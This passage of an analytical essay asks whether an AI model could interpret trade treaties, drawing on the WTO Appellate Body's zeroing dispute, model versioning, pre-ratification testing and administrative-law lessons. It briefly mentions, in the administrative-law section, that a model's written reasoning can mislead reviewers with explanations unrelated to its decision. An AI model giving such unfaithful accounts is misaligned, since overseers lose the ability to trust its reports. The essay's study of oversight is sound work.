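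Even a more capable interpreter would face questions that the treaty leaves open. The governments that negotiated the Anti-Dumping Agreement never settled zeroing, so either importing or exporting countries would object to any AI ruling on it. The AI could also give no answer. When Arbel and Hoffman required a strict majority among several models, the models gave no answer on 8 of 119 contracts. A treaty could send such cases back to the governments, but the state that benefits from the status quo would then win by default, so the parties would argue over when the system should abstain.

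### One reading everywhere

The Appellate Body had to demand "cogent reasons" for departing from its rulings because different people sat on each panel, and four panels had declined to follow its zeroing rulings in full. If one model decides every dispute, it can repeat an interpretation without any rule of precedent.

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, measured how regular such decisions can be. They reused an experiment in which 61 American federal judges had to choose which state's law governed a car accident. Kansas law capped the injured passenger's damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, while Nebraska law allowed the full $750,000. The legal materials favoured one answer in each version of the case. The judges chose that answer 52 per cent of the time, while GPT-5, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, chose it every time.

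Such regularity helps when the reading is right, but Posner and Saran warn that judges who depart from the formal answer may be using discretion the law gives them. Such departures may also help the law develop and keep public support. In their earlier study, *Judge AI*, they tried prompting an older model to rule more like professional judges, without success. The experience of the European Court of Human Rights gives their warning some support, because the court seems to have become more restrained towards established democracies as those democracies criticised it, and it survived. A model that nobody retrains would not adjust to criticism in this way. Anyone who retrained it to be more restrained would be making a choice that the court's judges made for themselves.

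Models are less consistent on some of the most contested questions. Jonathan Choi, who found models sensitive to wording, put five disputed legal questions to GPT-4.1, another older model, in 2,000 wordings each. By Arbel and Hoffman's calculation from Choi's figures, the verdict changed in at most 9 per cent of the rewordings for three questions, but in between 28 and 52 per cent for the other two. A treaty could make the first answer binding in later cases, but that would again be a rule of precedent, and the precedent might depend on how somebody phrased the first question.

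Appealing to a second AI model would be a weak check on the first. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared AI systems that grade written work against set criteria, and found that language models repeated nearly all of a specialised model's confident errors. Arbel and Hoffman also found strongly correlated errors among the models they used, so they think a panel of models lets the parties replicate a result but not independently verify it. Switching providers may not help much, since *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) puts the number of major models at only about three to five. None of these studies tested treaties, where the models might differ more.

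*LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes how a tool that improves one court's decisions can lower the overall quality of decisions once every court uses it, partly by creating dangerous precedents. When panels resisted the ban on zeroing, governments could see that experienced people read the agreement differently. If one model decided disputes at every level, governments would not get that warning.

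One advantage of a single model is that, if the parties agree on a different reading, engineers can build it in for every later dispute without having to persuade a reluctant panel. At the WTO, however, the difficulty was getting members to agree on a correction.

### From terms of office to model versions

An AI interpreter has no term of office, but companies retire old models, so someone must decide when to update it, what to retrain it on, which computers run it and what replaces it. Arbel and Hoffman would treat a model named in a contract like a technical standard. Under their rule, a contract that doesn't specify a version would also cover later versions, and parties who want to freeze the model must say so. In a treaty, this rule would let the developer change the interpreter without asking any government.

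If each update to the AI system needed consensus, one state could block it, as the United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body. The Appellate Body emptied as its members' terms ended, but software can keep running until somebody stops it, so a blocked update would leave the old version in place. The veto would therefore suit governments that liked that version's interpretations. A government that disliked them would have to cut off the system's money or computing power, or persuade the state that hosts it to switch it off. The host state would have a means of control that the other parties lacked.

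*Treaty-Following AI* suggests locking certified models against changes. It also cites secure facilities where companies let foreign governments inspect their source code. These measures could show that nobody had tampered with the interpreter, but the parties would still have to agree on who may lawfully change it.

Governments would also have to watch the people who configure the model. Appellate Body members worked part-time and relied on what the Council on Foreign Relations calls an increasingly powerful staff of full-time lawyers. The engineers who write an AI interpreter's standing instructions and choose which documents it can search would have similar influence, and governments would probably argue over who appoints them.

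### The objection to unelected interpreters

The Office of the US Trade Representative saw no legitimacy in "a rule imposed by three individuals sitting in Geneva" without the agreement of the United States or the approval of Congress. But all WTO member governments, including the United States, had at least accepted those individuals by consensus. An AI interpreter would probably come from a company based in one of the countries party to the agreement, and voters could not remove it.

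Many judges share the objection. In May 2025, a European judges' association presented the Ljubljana Statement, which says that AI "should never replace human judges". *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026), which quotes the statement, finds no judicial system in which AI has replaced human judges.

Supporters of an AI interpreter have a partial reply. USTR complained mainly about obligations that the United States had never accepted. If the parties tested the interpreter before signing, and Congress approved the treaty with the interpreter's answers attached, the United States would have agreed to those readings, whereas it never agreed to a ban on zeroing. This would not cover questions that nobody asked beforehand.

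### An illustration of when a state would block the interpreter

The numbers in this illustration are invented. A treaty is worth 10 a year to a state. The interpreter issues four rulings a year that affect the state, and each one gains or costs it 3. If the state loses a share *p* of the rulings, the treaty and the rulings together are worth

10 + 12(1 − *p*) − 12*p* = 22 − 24*p*.

Suppose the state can disable the interpreter and still keep benefits worth 6, much as the United States kept most of what it gained from WTO membership after 2019. The state does better by disabling the interpreter once 22 − 24*p* falls below 6, which happens when *p* exceeds 2/3. If doing so would leave it with nothing, it stays until *p* reaches about 0.92.

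| Share of rulings lost | Yearly value of staying | If blocking leaves 6 | If blocking leaves 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | Stays | Stays |
| 0.75 | 4 | Blocks | Stays |
| 0.90 | 0.4 | Blocks | Stays |
| 1.00 | −2 | Blocks | Blocks |

More generally, let *V* be the treaty's value, *F* what the state keeps after blocking, *n* the number of rulings a year and *s* the stake in each. The state blocks when

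*p* > 1/2 + (*V* − *F*)/(2*ns*).

More rulings bring this threshold closer to one half. If a fast, cheap interpreter decided eight cases a year instead of four, the threshold would fall from 0.67 to 0.58. Ending the delays could therefore make a blockade more likely.

Repeating one reading makes heavy losses for a state much more likely. Suppose the state has an even chance of winning on each open question. If forty rulings over ten years concern forty unrelated questions, the chance that it loses more than two thirds of them is about 2 per cent. If all forty depend on one clause, and the model reads that clause the same way each time, the state wins or loses all of them together, so the chance is 50 per cent.

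A state that knows it won't be able to block the interpreter will bargain harder before it signs, so the conflict remains. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to lose 25 per cent or 85 per cent of its cases. The treaty would be worth 16 at the lower rate and 1.6 at the higher rate, or 8.8 on average. If the state could block, it would keep 6 at the higher rate, and the average would be 11. Without the power to block, it would want another 2.2 a year in concessions, or a narrower mandate for the interpreter, before it signed.

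The model does badly on the case that inspired it. The United States lost up to about 90 per cent of the decided cases against it and won about 86 per cent of those it brought. With equal numbers of each, it would have lost about 52 per cent overall, well below the model's threshold of two thirds, yet it blocked the tribunal. The model can accommodate this if losses count for more than wins. If a loss subtracts 5 and a win still adds 3, the threshold falls to one half. This is plausible, since steel producers who lose protection may lobby harder than exporters who gain a market. But someone who chooses the weights after seeing the decision can explain almost any decision.

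The model also omits other governments' responses, such as retaliating or blocking rulings that the first state wins. It doesn't cover a state that ignores a ruling, or one that objects on principle, as the United States did over the late tyres report. And it assumes that a state knows roughly how often it will lose. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the United States was the strongest proponent of creating an appellate body, so it presumably expected better results than it got.

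### Testing the interpreter before ratification

The main difference from a human tribunal is that governments could test an AI interpreter before giving it any power. In 1994 they could not know how the Appellate Body's members would rule over the next 25 years. They could give an AI system thousands of hypothetical disputes and read its rulings before ratifying the treaty.

Such testing would reduce surprise. If a test showed that the system would count a state-owned steel mill as a public body, a government that objected could ask for a definition, an exception or a different model. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that the model could also generate events for the parties to test, which would partly make up for what negotiators fail to imagine. If the parties saw how the model filled a gap in the text, liked the result and left the text unchanged, they could fairly be said to have endorsed that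 reading.

If the governments run 3,000 independent tests and find no unacceptable answer, then by a standard statistical rule they can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of such answers is below about 0.1 per cent. That estimate holds only for disputes like the ones they tested. Litigants bring cases because the law is doubtful or the stakes are high, so the rate in real disputes could be far higher.

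Tests also reveal who will win and lose. Suppose a treaty is worth 10 a year to each of two states, and one unsettled clause will transfer 12 a year from one to the other. If each state thinks it has an even chance of winning the dispute over that clause, both value the treaty at 10 and sign it. If a test shows that the first state will win, the treaty is worth 22 to that state and −2 to the other, which will refuse to sign.

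The treaty still creates a total of 20, so the first state could offer the second something worth more than 2 and both would gain. Two governments might manage this, but it would be much harder for more than a hundred governments with many such clauses, especially since trade concessions are not as easy to divide as money.

Zeroing would probably have come up in any such test. If a model had read the draft Anti-Dumping Agreement as the Appellate Body later did, the United States, Canada and the European Communities would have demanded an express right to use the method. Japan and the other countries that wanted a ban would have asked for something in return. The negotiators might have compromised, or failed to reach an agreement at all. Because the text was ambiguous, governments were able to sign a treaty that gave them about 25 years of working dispute settlement, which may have been better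 than a clear text that nobody signed.

Governments might also hide what they learned from testing the model. Arbel and Hoffman point out that a party may dislike the model's prediction but stay silent because raising it would endanger the deal. A government that privately found a favourable reading would have even more reason to say nothing. Joint tests with published results would help, but if the model were widely available, richer governments could still run more private tests.

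The parties would have to repeat their tests after every update to the AI system, because the new version might answer the same questions differently.

Testing is therefore most useful when the parties left a gap by accident and have something to trade. It is most likely to prevent agreement when they left the text vague because they disagreed. Even then it has some value, because a failed negotiation may do less harm than a treaty whose members later spend years trying to disable its interpreter.

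### Lessons from administrative law

Legislatures faced a related problem when they created expert agencies to regulate railways, medicines and other technical subjects. Agencies know more about their subjects than the legislators who set them up or the courts that review them, and they may drift from their original purpose. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws lessons from American administrative law for letting AI systems make decisions about how to govern AI. Most of these lessons also apply to treaties.

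The first is to delegate for a specific, limited purpose. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and must be especially explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. Caputo suggests that some decisions may be unsuitable for delegation to AI. The parties to a treaty could likewise reserve decisions on national security or the legality of trade remedies for themselves.

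American courts used to defer to agencies' readings of the statutes that gave them their powers. The Supreme Court ended this deference in 2024 because, in Caputo's account, it left agencies with too much autonomy and too little oversight. Someone other than the AI interpreter should therefore decide how far the AI's mandate extends.

Caputo also recommends procedural checks. A court that cannot judge whether an agency made the best technical decision can still check that the agency considered the evidence and gave its real reasons, not ones made up afterwards. Caputo hopes that tools for examining a model's internal workings and monitoring its written reasoning could eventually offer more assurance than people get from human agencies. But a model's written reasoning can be misleading, so reviewers could approve a convincing explanation that had little to do with the decision.

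Public participation would protect countries outside a dispute. American agencies must announce proposed rules and consider comments on them. An AI interpreter could similarly publish a provisional reading and take submissions from every party to the agreement before that reading affected later disputes. With more than a hundred parties, consulting them would use up some of the time the AI system had saved.

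The comparison with an agency is weakest on supervision. Congress can amend a statute without every member's consent, and courts can set an agency's decision aside. WTO members had no comparable check on the Appellate Body. If states gave a human court the power to review the AI interpreter, that court would have the final word, and the states would have to work out how to control the court. Caputo presents the analysis as preliminary and acknowledges that administrative law often fits AI poorly.

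Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) is more doubtful. People usually control those who act for them by offering incentives, monitoring their work and punishing disloyalty. Kolt thinks these methods may fail with AI agents that work at great speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret. Governments could threaten an Appellate Body member with the loss of a second term, though this had little visible effect on the rulings. With a model, governments have no obvious equivalent to that threat, except changing or replacing it.

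A different design would leave the final word with people. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) proposes that an AI system should respect rights such as the right to life, as a designated system of human adjudicators would apply them. The AI would predict how the adjudicators would judge a planned action, and they would decide only a small minority of cases themselves. Under a treaty, an AI system could settle routine disputes in the same way, with appeals to a human tribunal. The appeals would mostly concern questions like zeroing, so the tribunal would have less work but might provoke just as much anger.

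### Comparing the responses open to states

| Response | Record of the human tribunals | Main risk with an AI interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Workable override | Three NAFTA ministers corrected a reading in under four months; WTO members never used their power | States that gain from a reading refuse to change it |
| Fixed term for each model version | Expiring terms let one state empty the Appellate Body; Strasbourg judges serve single terms, and an assembly elects them by majority | One state blocks the successor |
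| Narrow mandate | The Appellate Body interpreted the limits on its own powers | The system, or its operator, interprets the mandate broadly |
| Fallback if the interpreter is disabled | The WTO had none, and losing governments appealed into the void; MPIA members can use arbitration | States agree to the fallback only if they expect to win under it |

Overrides have worked best in treaties with few parties, such as NAFTA. In a larger treaty, a majority of the governments outside the dispute could be allowed to override the AI interpreter, though allies might still vote for one another. A majority could also use an override to take away rights that a minority had bargained for, as southern African leaders did when they barred individuals from bringing cases to their tribunal.

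A fixed term for each version of the AI system would give the parties regular chances to reconsider the interpreter. It could also recreate the Appellate Body's vacancies if a new version needed everyone's consent. Choosing the successor by majority would avoid this, as it does for judges at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The treaty must also set out what happens if the vote fails. Governments that like the old version have a reason to obstruct the vote if that version continues, while those that want no interpreter have a reason to obstruct it if the old version lapses. Temporary human arbitrators could take over until a successor is chosen, with an outside official appointing people to any empty seats, as NAFTA allowed.

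A narrow mandate would lower the stakes of each ruling. In the illustration, halving the value of each ruling to 1.5 raises the threshold for blocking from 0.67 to 0.83. Judging by the record, general wording is unlikely to keep a mandate narrow. The DSU barred the Appellate Body from adding obligations, and the MPIA limited its arbitrators to necessary issues, yet critics still accused both of inventing rules. An AI system offers one improvement, because someone outside it can control which questions it receives. It cannot rule on a security exception if nobody sends it the case. Someone would have to decide which borderline questions to send, and no single party should control that decision.

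A fallback reduces what a state gains from a blockade. If a disabled interpreter's last ruling took effect, or the case went automatically to human arbitrators, the blocking state might keep 3 instead of 6. The threshold would then rise to 0.79. Goodwill is a poor substitute for such a rule. WITA (2022) lists the European Union, China and Brazil among the governments that had appealed to the empty Appellate Body, although all three had joined the MPIA. The MPIA's record is encouraging, but its members chose to join, so it is weak evidence of whether a fallback would hold a reluctant state.

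The override has the better record for treaties among two or three states. A large treaty needs a fallback more, because its members will seldom agree on a correction and one aggrieved state may be able to disable the interpreter. A fallback that binds everyone would still make negotiations harder, since states would have less chance of escaping a bad result.

### Predictions and what would refute them

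| Prediction | Conditions | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Governments object more to invented obligations than to delay | A treaty with many parties and important open terms | After fifty contested rulings, most official complaints concern speed, cost or technical faults |
| An aggrieved state attacks the model's updates, hosting or funding before it leaves the treaty | One state can hold these up, and leaving is costly | Such states usually leave first, or accept long runs of important losses without using their veto |
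| Small groups correct readings more often than large ones | Corrections need the consent of governments that gained | Groups of more than fifty states regularly correct readings despite that requirement |
| Testing before ratification leads to more exceptions and some failed negotiations | The parties share the test results | Treaties with such testing attract as many parties as similar ones without it, and have no more exceptions |
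| Large states accept provisional AI readings before they accept final ones | The treaty covers trade or security | Several large powers give an AI system final authority without first trying provisional readings |

The first prediction is the safest because it requires only that AI systems work quickly and that treaties stay incomplete. The second relies heavily on the example of the United States, which was unusually able to withstand the effects of a blockade, though the southern African leaders also left seats empty instead of dissolving their tribunal at once. The prediction about testing has the least evidence because no government has negotiated a treaty this way.

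All five predictions could be too pessimistic if governments resented the people on the Appellate Body more than its rulings. American officials suggested that some Appellate Body members saw themselves as judges of an international court. Losing governments might accept the same decision more readily from an AI system with no career or reputation to advance. Researchers could test this cheaply by showing trade officials and legislators the same adverse ruling and telling half of them that a human tribunal wrote it and the other half that an AI system did. If the second group were much more willing to comply, the WTO would be a poor guide to how states would treat an AI interpreter.
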